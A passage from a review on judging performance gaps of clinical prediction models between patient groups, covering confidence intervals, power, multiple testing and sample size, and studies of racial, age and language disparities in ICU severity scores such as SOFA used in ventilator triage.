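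A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another, so both need checking. Roy and colleagues adjusted the predictions for each insurance group in 48 runs on synthetic patients. Calibration improved in 33 runs, but the equalized odds difference shrank in 19 and grew in 28.

The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems to, because the measures serve different purposes. Net benefit is the best measure for deciding whether a hospital should use a model for a group at all, calibration for judging whether a doctor can rely on the predicted risk, and sensitivity for finding which patients the alert misses. An evaluator of a sepsis alert would put sensitivity first and report positive predictive value with it, since nurses may come to ignore alerts for a group in which most are false. For a readmission programme with limited places, the evaluator should report cross-group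 AUROC alongside sensitivity at the cut-off staff use. Evaluators should name the leading measure before they see any results. Six groups and five measures give 30 numbers, and someone who chooses afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the model look fair or unfair.

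## Telling a real difference from chance

A model's measured sensitivity for a group would differ slightly if the hospital had happened to admit other patients. Before evaluators attribute a gap between two groups to the model, they need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. That depends mostly on how many events the smaller group had.

### Why events matter more than patients

Suppose a model flags 12 of 20 deaths in one group and 120 of 200 in another. Sensitivity is 60% in both, but the second figure is much more reliable. A 95% confidence interval expresses this as a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The Wilson interval suits proportions because it works for small groups and never goes below 0% or above 100%. For n events, an observed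 share p and z = 1.96, it is:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 39% to 78% for 12 of 20 deaths and 53% to 67% for 120 of 200. The table extends the example to other group sizes. Its last column uses a formula for the uncertainty of AUROC that *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) recommends for planning validation studies.

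| Deaths in the group | Patients, if 10% die | 95% interval for a sensitivity of 60% | 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 39–78% | 0.70–0.90 |
| 50 | 500 | 46–72% | 0.74–0.86 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50–69% | 0.75–0.85 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 53–67% | 0.77–0.83 |
| 370 | 3,700 | 55–65% | 0.78–0.82 |

Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 points requires about 370 deaths, or 3,700 patients at 10% mortality. For sepsis, which affects about 3.3% of hospital patients, the same precision would require more than 11,000 patients. The Stanford test of the Boston mortality model included about 33 deaths among Black patients.

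The false-positive rate can usually be measured more precisely than sensitivity because it depends on the patients without the event, who are usually far more numerous. In the invented example, group B has 200 deaths and 1,800 survivors, so its false-positive rate of 10% is accurate to within about 1.4 points, but its sensitivity only to within about 7. A trivial gap in false alarms can therefore be statistically clear while a serious gap in missed cases is not.

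### An interval for the difference

Evaluators also need a confidence interval for the gap in sensitivity between groups, and they often use the bootstrap to get one. A program draws patients at random from each group, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original group. It then recalculates both sensitivities and the gap between them, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps form the interval. The program should draw patients rather than hospital stays, because repeated stays by one person are not independent.

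The model flagged 640 of 800 deaths in group A and 120 of 200 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 13 to 27 points. In a study with a tenth as many deaths (64 of 80 flagged in group A and 12 of 20 in group B), the gap would be the same, but the interval would run from about −3 to 43 points. The smaller study could not rule out equal performance or a gap twice as large.

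The bootstrap is unreliable when a group has very few events. If a model flagged all four deaths in a group, every redrawn sample would also have a sensitivity of 100%, and the interval would have no width. The Wilson interval for four out of four is 51% to 100%.

Checking whether two groups' separate confidence intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test for a difference between them. If a model flags 140 of 200 deaths in one group and 120 of 200 in another, the intervals are 63–76% and 53–67%, which overlap, but the interval for the 10-point gap runs from about 1 to 19 points and excludes zero.

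### What counts as equal

In a large enough study, even a gap of half a percentage point will be statistically significant, though it may not matter to anyone. Evaluators should therefore decide on the smallest difference that matters before they see any results. For the share of deaths a model misses, they might choose 10 percentage points, which means one more missed death for every ten deaths.

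Evaluators can then compare the whole interval with the 10-point limit. An interval of 13 to 27 points lies entirely above 10, so the gap is real and large enough to matter. If the interval lay entirely between −10 and 10, they could call the model's performance equivalent in the two groups. An interval of −3 to 43 supports neither conclusion, so they should report the result as inconclusive.

Showing that a model performs equally well in two groups takes a lot of data. Suppose its sensitivity is 80% in both groups and the larger group has 800 deaths. Even if the measured gap is zero, the smaller group needs about 67 deaths for the gap's 95% confidence interval to fit within 10 percentage points either way, and about 355 for it to fit within 5.

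Evaluators can also calculate in advance how likely they are to detect a real gap, which is called the power of the test. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap between sensitivities p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many events:

events per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a gap between 80% and 60% requires about 79 events in each group, a gap between 80% and 70% about 290, and a gap between 80% and 75% about 1,090.

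### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no difference. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 20 tests, the evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, so it suits a search for gaps that somebody will check later.

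Either correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, which is a serious problem when groups are small. A missed gap could leave a group with a worse model for years, while a false alarm usually leads to some extra analysis. Evaluators can preserve more of their ability to detect real gaps by testing a few comparisons that they chose in advance and reporting the rest, with intervals, as descriptive.

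### How a non-significant result became a finding of fairness

P-WIN is a machine-learning model that predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran it at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia from January to April 2026, recalculating each child's risk every 30 minutes without showing staff the alerts. Deterioration meant a cardiac arrest, an emergency dose of adrenaline, an unplanned breathing tube, or connection to a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Of 1,005 patients, 62 had a total of 99 such events. P-WIN raised an alert between 1 and 24 hours before 73% of them, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing tool.

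| | Sensitivity | 95% interval | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.83 | 0.72–0.93 | – |
| Black | 0.57 | 0.33–0.81 | 0.07 (against white) |
| Other races | 0.69 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.24 (against white) |
| Private insurance | 0.76 | 0.63–0.87 | – |
| Medicaid | 0.71 | 0.58–0.83 | 0.64 (against private) |

Tweedy and colleagues reported that P-WIN "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups" because no difference was statistically significant. But the model missed 43% of events in Black children and 17% in white children. The p-value for this gap was 0.07, which means that if the model were equally sensitive for both groups, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. It does not mean that the model is probably equally sensitive for both. A rough interval for the gap, calculated from the two published intervals, runs from about 0 to 52 percentage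 points.

The study was also too small to settle the question. Even if the true sensitivities were 83% and 57%, a study would need about 45 events in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and only 15 of the 62 children with events were Black. The significance test treats the 99 events as independent, although some children had several, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-value reflects.

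Tweedy and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's discussion than in its results section. They write that the small number of events in some groups limits firm conclusions, and they call for more testing over a longer period. They also cite an earlier evaluation on patients from 2021 and 2022 that found no bias by sex, race or ethnicity. A reader who sees only the results section would still think they had established fairness.

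### Two papers that state what their intervals cannot settle

Two papers from autumn 2026 handle similar uncertainty better. In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive care records from Mass General Brigham. The model simulates 50 possible futures for each patient and estimates the risk of an event from how often it occurs in them. They compared the model's average AUROC over 19 outcomes with that of the strongest conventional model, overall and in 14 patient groups, four of which are in the table.

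| | Stays | Fewest events for any outcome | TWICE's AUROC | Difference from the conventional model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7,058 | 35 | 0.834 | +0.001 (−0.008 to +0.009) |
| Black | 705 | 4 | 0.846 | +0.008 (−0.019 to +0.033) |
| Asian | 276 | 1 | 0.849 | −0.008 (−0.045 to +0.026) |
| Hispanic | 732 | 3 | 0.850 | +0.018 (−0.001 to +0.038) |

Only one of the 14 intervals excluded zero, and it favoured TWICE among patients who met the criteria for a type of severe breathing failure. Lyu and colleagues point out that chance alone would produce about one such interval among 14 groups, and they call the comparisons descriptive. They did correct the main comparison of the two models for multiple testing. Intervals for nine of the 19 outcomes excluded zero, and seven of these differences remained significant after Holm's correction.

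The paper also reports the fewest events for any outcome in each group, so readers can judge how fragile an average is. For Asian patients, the AUROC for at least one outcome depends on a single patient stay. The intervals compare two models within one group, so they cannot show whether TWICE works equally well for Black and white patients. That would require an interval for the difference between 0.846 and 0.834, which the paper does not give.

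Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, tested PRISM, a model that answers 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency department patients, such as whether they will need intensive care. AUROC fell steadily with age, from 0.928 for patients under 40 to 0.868 for those aged 85 and over. The AUROC intervals overlapped for 20 of the 21 pairs of groups defined by age, sex or ethnicity, the exception being patients aged 40 to 54 and those aged 85 and over. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients was larger, but their intervals overlapped, probably because few patients under 40 had events.

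Overlap is a crude test, as the example of 140 and 120 flagged deaths showed, so some of the other 20 pairs may also differ. Shafiq and colleagues treat neither the overlaps as evidence of equality nor the one separated pair as proof of a disparity. They also found that groups with more events tended to have a lower AUROC (a correlation of −0.78 after they left out Hispanic patients). They say that a difference in case mix could explain this, but that their data do not establish the cause.

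### How many patients a study needs

Researchers can avoid inconclusive results by calculating the sample size they need before they collect data. A common rule of thumb is at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration plot. Riley and colleagues consider these numbers only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and on how widely its predicted risks vary. In their method, researchers specify the expected event rate, AUROC, calibration and spread of predicted risks, and how narrow they want each confidence interval to be. They then calculate a sample size for each performance measure and use the largest.

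One example is a model that predicts whether adults hospitalized with COVID-19 will need breathing support or intensive care, or die. In earlier data, its AUROC was 0.77 and 43% of patients deteriorated.

| Measure | Intended width of the 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of observed to expected events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
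| Net benefit at a 30% threshold, as a share of its maximum | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study therefore needs at least 949 patients. To see how much calibration curves vary by chance at this size, the researchers simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model and drew a curve for each. With 949 patients, the observed risk at a given predicted risk varied by about 5 to 15 percentage points between studies. With 100 events, it varied by 20 to 25 points, enough to make a well-calibrated model look badly wrong. Narrowing the interval for the calibration slope to a width of 0.2 would require 2,137 patients and improve the curves only slightly.

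These numbers are for one population. An evaluator who wants the same precision in a group that makes up 5% of patients needs about 949 patients from that group, or about 19,000 in total, if the group has a similar event rate and spread of risks.

Even a study of the calculated size can turn out less precise than planned, because nobody knows the model's true performance beforehand. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to account for this uncertainty. A program draws a plausible value for the model's true performance from earlier evidence, simulates a validation study and records the width of its intervals. After many repetitions, researchers can choose a size at which, for example, 90% of the simulated studies are precise enough. They can do the same calculation for a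 minority group. In the COVID-19 example, a far smaller study was enough to decide whether using the model would do more good than harm.

A model trained on few patients from a group may give those patients very uncertain predictions. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, showed how to estimate this uncertainty before training. The variance of a patient's predicted log-odds equals a quantity that depends on the patient's characteristics, divided by the number of patients in the training data. This quantity is larger for patients with unusual characteristics. Quadrupling the number of training patients therefore roughly halves the width of everyone's uncertainty interval, but the interval starts out wider for patients from a rare group.

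They applied the method to 20,413 intensive care patients in Boston, 17% of whom developed sudden kidney injury. A standard calculation for a model with nine inputs gave a minimum sample size of 511 patients. At that size, a patient with a true risk of 20% would typically have an interval from about 10% to 40%. The intervals at that size were 17 percentage points wide on average, compared with 2.7 for the full dataset.

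Their results by ethnicity depended on whether ethnicity was a model input. Without it, the average width with 511 patients was 17 points for both white and Asian patients. With it, the minimum rose to 795 patients, and precision differed between groups:

| | Share of patients | Average width of the interval | Average chance of falling on the wrong side of a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 13 points | 10% |
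| Black | 8% | 24 points | 13% |
| Hispanic | 4% | 29 points | 16% |
| Asian | 2% | 35 points | 19% |
| All patients | 100% | 17 points | 11% |

Adding ethnicity may improve predictions for small groups, but the model then has to estimate its effect from very few patients. By the rough rule above, narrowing the intervals for Asian patients to 13 points would take nearly 6,000 patients in total. Leaving ethnicity out does not guarantee accurate predictions for Asian patients. The calculation assumes that the model has the right inputs and form, so it measures only how much predictions would vary between training samples.

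### Testing the evaluation itself

Evaluators working with real patients don't know the true performance gap, so they can't tell whether their tests would have found it. Roy and colleagues generated synthetic patients for KAISEN, their system for checking models for unequal performance. They created 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, built known differences into the data, and repeated this three times with new patients. They then tested for gaps across 15 attributes, such as race, income and disability.

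To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome and counted how often the shuffled data gave an equalized odds difference at least as large as the real one. They corrected the results for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. For each attribute, they also estimated the smallest gap they could reliably detect, based on the number of events in its smallest group.

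| | Average gap | Events in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.509 | 39 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 0.274 | 9 | 0.60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 0.185 | 123 | 0.16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 0.113 | 30 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 0.095 | 112 | 0.17 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 0.034 | 149 | 0.15 | 0 of 16 |

Age and disability had gaps of similar size, but the gap for disability was significant in every disease and the gap for age was significant in none. Across the 15 attributes, the correlation between the rank of the gap and the number of diseases with a significant result was 0.56. When the researchers divided each gap by the smallest detectable one, the correlation rose to 0.78. Significance therefore depended heavily on how many events the smallest group had, and the result for age did not prove equal performance.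 Combined groups had the largest gaps, but some had so few events that the researchers did not test them.

The smallest detectable gap is only a rough guide. The gap for disability was little more than half that size but was still significant every time. One possible reason is that the formula considers only patients with the event, while the test also uses false-positive rates, which are based on many more patients.

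Other parts of the system failed without warning, including a diagnostic that tries to explain a gap. It replaces the inputs suspected of misleading the model with typical values from a better-off group and measures how much the predictions change. It also checks whether the model's predictions disagree unusually often with the recorded outcomes in the affected group, which would suggest wrong labels. When Roy and colleagues gave it the right inputs and built in at most one cause, it was correct in all 144 cases. When they gave it unrelated inputs, it missed the true cause in all 48 cases, reporting no material disparity in 36 and attributing the gap to the labels in 12. Its output did not show whether the model was fair or the diagnostic had tested the wrong inputs. When both causes were present, it identified only one, the model in 21 cases and the labels in 27.

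They also tested a monitor for detecting a growing gap between patients on Medicaid or without insurance and those with commercial insurance. It calculates the gap in successive batches of 1,200 patients, adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds its usual level, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. At the middle setting, it detected 40 of 48 changes and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three sets of synthetic patients. Seven of the eight missed changes came from another set, in which the gap fluctuated more from the start. The monitor sets a higher limit when the gap fluctuates more, so it was least sensitive in the set where changes were already hardest to see. No setting detected every change.

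These figures come from data the researchers designed, so they do not show how often such failures happen in hospitals. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap and the number of events in the smallest group next to every result, and listing the inputs a diagnostic examined. For a monitor, they advise first choosing an acceptable false alarm rate, then setting the alarm threshold using data from the hospital where the monitor will run.

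## Differences found in intensive care models

Many intensive care studies use MIMIC or eICU, so they often test models on overlapping patients. Agreement between two such studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between studies of different hospitals.

### Early evidence from clinical notes

Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019), in *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, compared the error rates of two models based on clinical notes. One predicted death in hospital using notes from 25,879 intensive care stays longer than 48 hours in MIMIC-III. The other predicted readmission within 30 days using 4,214 notes on 3,202 psychiatric patients at a New England hospital. Both models added up weights given to the 5,000 most frequent words. The AUROC for death was 0.84, and adding age, race, sex and insurance raised it only to 0.85.

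The researchers compared the share of wrong predictions in each group:

| | Highest error rate, death in intensive care | Highest error rate, psychiatric readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women | Women (not significant) |
| Insurance | Public | Private |
| Race | Rates differed between groups | Black patients (not significant) |

The reversal for insurance probably reflects which group had more events. Publicly insured patients died more often in the intensive care data, privately insured patients were readmitted more often in the psychiatric data, and in both cases that group had the higher error rate. When events are rare and a model seldom predicts them, it misses most of them, and each miss counts as an error. In Röösli and colleagues' count from the same Boston database, 15.3% of Medicare stays and 10.2% of privately insured stays ended in death, so a model that predicted survival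 for everyone would have exactly those error rates.

Chen and colleagues suggest that notes capture patients better in the setting their group uses more regularly, which they take to be intensive care for publicly insured patients and the psychiatric hospital for privately insured patients. If so, those groups should have lower error rates in those settings, but theirs were higher. The significance tests are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers repeated the analysis on 50 random splits of the same patients.

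The study is better evidence that the groups had different illnesses. A program that sorts words into topics found more about dialysis and pacemakers in the intensive care notes of publicly insured patients, and more about fractures and lymphoma in the notes of privately insured patients.

### Severity scores and overpredicted deaths

In *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested how well three severity scores predicted death in hospital. They tested APACHE IVa on 122,919 eICU admissions and OASIS, which uses ten inputs from the first 24 hours, on 43,823 MIMIC-III admissions. They tested SOFA on both databases.

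Each of the three scores ranked patients about equally well in most groups. AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.89 for APACHE IVa and from 0.75 to 0.77 for OASIS, and neither score's AUROC was consistently higher for one group. SOFA's AUROC was 0.77 to 0.79 in eICU for all groups except Asian patients, for whom it was 0.72.

The scores differed more in calibration. The table gives the ratio of observed to predicted deaths for APACHE IVa and OASIS. SOFA has no built-in predicted risk, so the researchers compared death rates among patients with similar scores.

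| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE IVa, eICU: observed/predicted deaths | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| OASIS, MIMIC-III: observed/predicted deaths | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Died with SOFA 0–7, eICU | 5.2% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Died with SOFA 0–7, MIMIC-III | 5.6% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Died with SOFA 8–11, eICU | 26.4% | 28.6% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| Died with SOFA 8–11, MIMIC-III | 24.4% | 18.2% | 28.5% | 29.6% |

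A ratio of 0.67 means that for every three deaths APACHE IVa predicted among Black patients, two occurred. Both scores overpredicted deaths in every group, perhaps because care has improved since the scores were developed. But better care should lower every group's ratio about equally, so it does not explain why the ratios were lower for Black patients. The difference between Black and white patients was significant in both databases, while the difference between Hispanic and white patients was significant only in the Boston database.

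The evidence on SOFA is weaker. At scores of 8 to 11, where staff reconsider treatment under some triage rules, death rates differed significantly by ethnicity only in the Boston database. In eICU, the four rates were within 2.5 percentage points of each other, a spread that chance could easily explain. Above 11, the differences were not significant in either database.

Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the scores wrongly use the same baseline for every patient. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, is high every day in someone with chronic kidney disease. A score counts that value as new organ failure, although the patient may be close to their usual state. Black and Hispanic patients were also younger and may have had less chronic illness in other respects. In the University of Virginia news release *ICUs Overpredict Risk of Death for Black, Hispanic Patients, Study Finds*,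 co-author David Stone says the team does not know the cause, but he suspects social and long-term health problems that the scores do not measure.

When hospitals are compared by APACHE IVa, this overprediction would make a unit that treats mostly Black patients look better than it is.

The study left out patients whose ethnicity was missing or unknown. The researchers thought it extremely unlikely that this information was missing for any systematic reason, but later data from the same Boston hospital make that doubtful.

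### Rationing ventilators by predicted survival

Crisis standards of care are rules for deciding who gets life support when there is not enough for everyone. In the US, they give priority to the patients most likely to survive, and most use SOFA scores to help estimate survival. If SOFA overpredicts deaths among Black patients, a Black patient can lose a ventilator to a white patient who is no more likely to survive.

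Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, applied three published triage systems to 111,885 eICU encounters at 118 hospitals. Of these encounters, 16,688 were with Black patients and the rest were with white patients. The systems sort patients into priority tiers by SOFA score, and in a severe shortage only the top tier would receive life support.

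| System | SOFA scores in the top tier | Black patients in the tier who died | White patients in the tier who died | Black patients wrongly left out in a severe shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 2.7% | 3.8% | 2,601 (15.6%) |
| New York | 0–7 | 4.0% | 5.1% | 1,501 (9.0%) |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 4.6% | 5.7% | 1,086 (6.5%) |

Within the same hospital, the odds of death in the top tier were 27% to 35% lower for Black patients than for white patients. Some difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and the admission diagnosis, and after they excluded patients with limits on their treatment. The kidney component appeared to contribute. Black patients had lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score, which fits the explanation about creatinine. They had higher odds of death than white patients with the same blood-clotting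 score.

The numbers in the last column depend on a debatable definition. Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients until the average death rate among those eligible for life support was the same for both races. Under the Pennsylvania system, this took two extra points, so the 2,601 patients had scores of 6 or 7. Among patients with scores of 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of white patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients in the top tier. Many of the 2,601 were therefore at much higher risk than the typical white patient who kept priority. Comparing patients just above and just below the cut-off would probably give a smaller number.

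Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, scored 1,127 patients at two Miami hospitals in 2020 and found no association between race or ethnicity and priority. After adjustment, the average priority score was the same for Black and white patients, with a confidence interval from 11% lower to 12% higher. This finding is compatible with the eICU result, because the study compared only how many patients fell into each tier, not how many in each tier survived. In the eICU data, Black and white patients were also spread almost equally across the tiers, with 66.9% and 68.0% in Pennsylvania's top tier, and the gap appeared only in the death rates within a tier.

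*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that, among 2,320 COVID-19 patients in the Yale New Haven hospitals, Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a SOFA score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, which covers the same hospital system, also found higher scores in Black COVID-19 patients, but no significant difference in deaths. Overprediction of Black patients' risk of death would produce this pattern, although a non-significant difference does not prove that death rates were equal.

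*Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the priority scores given to 498 intensive care patients at six Boston-area hospitals in spring 2020, when staff feared running out of ventilators. The score combined SOFA with an assessment of other illnesses or life expectancy. It put 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) in the lowest-priority group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). The p-value was 0.046, and with so few patients, one or two different scores could have changed the conclusion.

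This gap could arise without any prediction error. In the Boston-area data, 26.6% of Black patients and 20.8% of white patients died, a difference that chance could explain. Riviello and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate score could widen racial disparities, because racism makes people ill and the rules favour healthier patients.

The Boston-area hospitals added beds and ventilators and never used the scores, so the studies can only estimate what the rules would have done.

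### Leaving age out of triage rules

In 2020 the civil rights office of the US health department warned against denying care because of stereotypes or judgements about a person's worth based on age. Many states then gave age less weight in their triage rules or dropped it. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, measured the effect on accuracy. They studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 hospitals around Chicago and St Louis from 2020 to 2022, choosing the sample so that 90% had COVID-19. They built a new score at the Chicago-area hospitals and tested it at the St Louis ones:

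new score = SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18)

Each decade of age counts as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 8 gets a score of 11.1, and an 80-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets 21.1. SOFA alone would give the 80-year-old priority.

In St Louis, SOFA predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. For patients over 80 it predicted 14%, and 31% died. Its AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Adding age raised this to 0.62, which is still poor. (The paper's abstract gives 0.66, which is the result at the hospitals where the researchers built the score.)

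Black patients who become critically ill tend to be younger, so SOFA's omission of age could explain part of the overprediction for them. Adding age helped only a little. In St Louis, 12.0% of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death or hospice care, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and the new score 13.4%. In Chicago, 20.5% ended that way, while SOFA predicted 23.6% and the new score 22.7%. Hermsen and colleagues attribute part of the remaining overprediction to creatinine. They argue for correcting SOFA itself, because a triage rule that used race would explicitly rank patients by it. Their results come from patients with COVID-19 and may not apply to other emergencies.

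### SOFA-2 by age, language and race

The validation of SOFA-2, the 2025 revision, covered more than three million intensive care admissions in nine countries but did not compare patient groups. Ellen and colleagues compared them in March 2026, using first-day scores from the 64,015 MIMIC-IV stays described earlier. The outcome, death in intensive care or within six hours of leaving it, occurred in 4,596 patients (7.2%).

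| | Stays | Died | AUROC | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–44 | 8,428 | 4.1% | 0.85 | −0.44 |
| Age 45–64 | 20,726 | 5.8% | 0.80 | −0.31 |
| Age 65–74 | 14,735 | 6.9% | 0.75 | −0.08 |
| Age 75 and over | 20,126 | 10.1% | 0.72 | +0.39 |
| English speakers | 57,879 | 7.1% | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Speakers of other languages | 5,789 | 7.2% | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| White | 42,338 | 6.0% | 0.77 | −0.18 |
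| Black | 5,833 | 6.0% | 0.79 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 2,285 | 5.4% | 0.76 | −0.26 |
| Asian | 1,925 | 6.9% | 0.74 | +0.03 |
| Race unknown | 9,163 | 14.1% | 0.74 | +0.65 |
| Private insurance | 18,073 | 4.7% | 0.81 | −0.42 |
| Medicaid | 9,149 | 6.1% | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| Medicare | 33,789 | 8.5% | 0.73 | +0.16 |

Age made the largest difference. When SOFA-2 gives a 10% risk, the intercepts correspond to an actual risk of about 7% at ages 18 to 44 and about 14% at 75 and over. First-day organ measurements leave out frailty and long-term illness, although an earlier study found little improvement from combining SOFA with a frailty scale. Decisions to withdraw life support might also raise death rates among older patients, but Ellen and colleagues could not take these decisions into account.

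The AUROC gap between English speakers and others was 0.04 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.07), which is statistically clear but below the 0.05 that the researchers set as potentially meaningful for care. SOFA-2 ranked patients by risk equally well among men and among women, but it slightly overpredicted deaths in men and underpredicted them in women.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) had found similar gaps with the original SOFA score in *Evaluating Prognostic Bias of Critical Illness Severity Scores*, which analysed 173,930 encounters from MIMIC and eICU. The AUROC of SOFA fell from 0.812 in the youngest patients to 0.673 in the oldest, and that of APACHE IVa fell from 0.882 to 0.754. For SOFA, observed deaths were 0.55 to 0.60 times the predicted number in the youngest group and 1.54 to 1.57 times in the oldest. SOFA also greatly underpredicted deaths among patients who did not speak English, but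 Ellen and colleagues did not find this error with SOFA-2. The two studies' language results are not independent, because both use data from the same Boston hospital and some of the same years.

Liu and colleagues also report that APACHE IVa underpredicted deaths at every age, whereas Sarkar and colleagues found fewer deaths in eICU than predicted (10,562 against 14,097). The two teams selected different eICU patients, but that hardly seems enough to reverse the result, and one of them may have made an error.

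### Why the results on race differ

Ellen and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between patients of different recorded races, and Sarkar and colleagues also found no pattern in ranking. Calibration did differ between the groups.

SOFA-2 gives points, not probabilities, so Ellen and colleagues converted the points into risks by fitting one curve to all 64,015 stays. Fitting the curve this way makes the average predicted risk match the overall death rate, so underprediction in one group must be offset by overprediction in others. The many deaths among patients of unknown race raise the curve, which makes SOFA-2 seem to overpredict for most other racial groups. Therefore, only comparisons between groups are informative. The calibration intercept was −0.10 for Black patients and −0.18 for white patients, so SOFA-2 did not overpredict more for Black patients than for white patients.

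The results of Ellen and colleagues may differ from those of earlier studies for several reasons. SOFA-2 has new cut-offs and new rules for dialysis, which may have reduced the error from creatinine. Ellen and colleagues also studied more recent patients and counted deaths in intensive care, while the earlier studies counted deaths anywhere in the hospital. The choice of hospital cannot fully explain the difference, since Sarkar and colleagues found their largest gaps in Boston.

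Missing race records could also hide a gap. There were 1,293 deaths among patients of unknown race, nearly four times the 349 among patients recorded as Black. If staff failed to record race more often for dying Black patients than for dying white patients, the recorded groups would look more alike than they are. Excluding patients of unknown race, as Sarkar and colleagues did in the earlier Boston data, would remove a group with about twice the usual death rate.

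Ellen and colleagues tested only SOFA-2, so their results can't separate the effect of the new score from that of the new data. To do that, researchers would have to run the original SOFA and SOFA-2 on the same patients and compare the results by race.

### Moving a model between hospitals

The performance gap between patient groups can also change when a model is used at a different hospital. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained a separate death-prediction model at each of the ten eICU hospitals with the largest number of suitable stays. Each model used the same 14 inputs, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, and was trained on 1,631 stays. The researchers then tested each model at the other hospitals. They flagged patients whose predicted risk exceeded the test hospital's death rate, and compared the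 share of deaths missed among Black, Hispanic and Asian patients, taken as one group, with the share missed among all other patients.

| | Models from one hospital: median (middle half) | Models from one US region: median (middle half) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778–0.832) | 0.804 (0.795–0.813) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725–0.983) | 0.968 (0.904–1.018) |
| Gap in missed deaths, in either direction | 9 points (5–17) | 4 points (2–7) |

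The gap sometimes disadvantaged the minority group and sometimes everyone else. It also varied independently of AUROC and calibration, so a hospital that checked only a new model's overall performance could not have predicted it. In Singh and colleagues' analysis, race was linked directly to nine of the 14 inputs, and four of those also differed between hospitals. They suggest this may explain the variation, because what a model learns about a group at one hospital may not hold at another.

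However, chance probably accounts for much of the variation. If 6% of 1,631 patients die and a fifth of those deaths are in the minority group, that group has only about 20 deaths, too few to measure sensitivity to within 15 points. One hospital had only 74 minority patients. When the researchers pooled hospitals by region and used 5,000 stays, the gaps shrank by more than half, as expected if small samples had inflated them. For a model moved from the Midwest to the West, the gap was 6 points, with an interval from −8 to 17.

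Singh and colleagues tested whether such gaps exceeded zero and reported a p-value of about 0.00001. But they ran the test on 100 repeated samples of the same patients, which can make a chance difference look certain. They also combined three minority groups, which could have hidden differences between them. The study shows that a gap measured at one hospital does not reliably predict the gap at another, but it does not show how much the true gaps vary.

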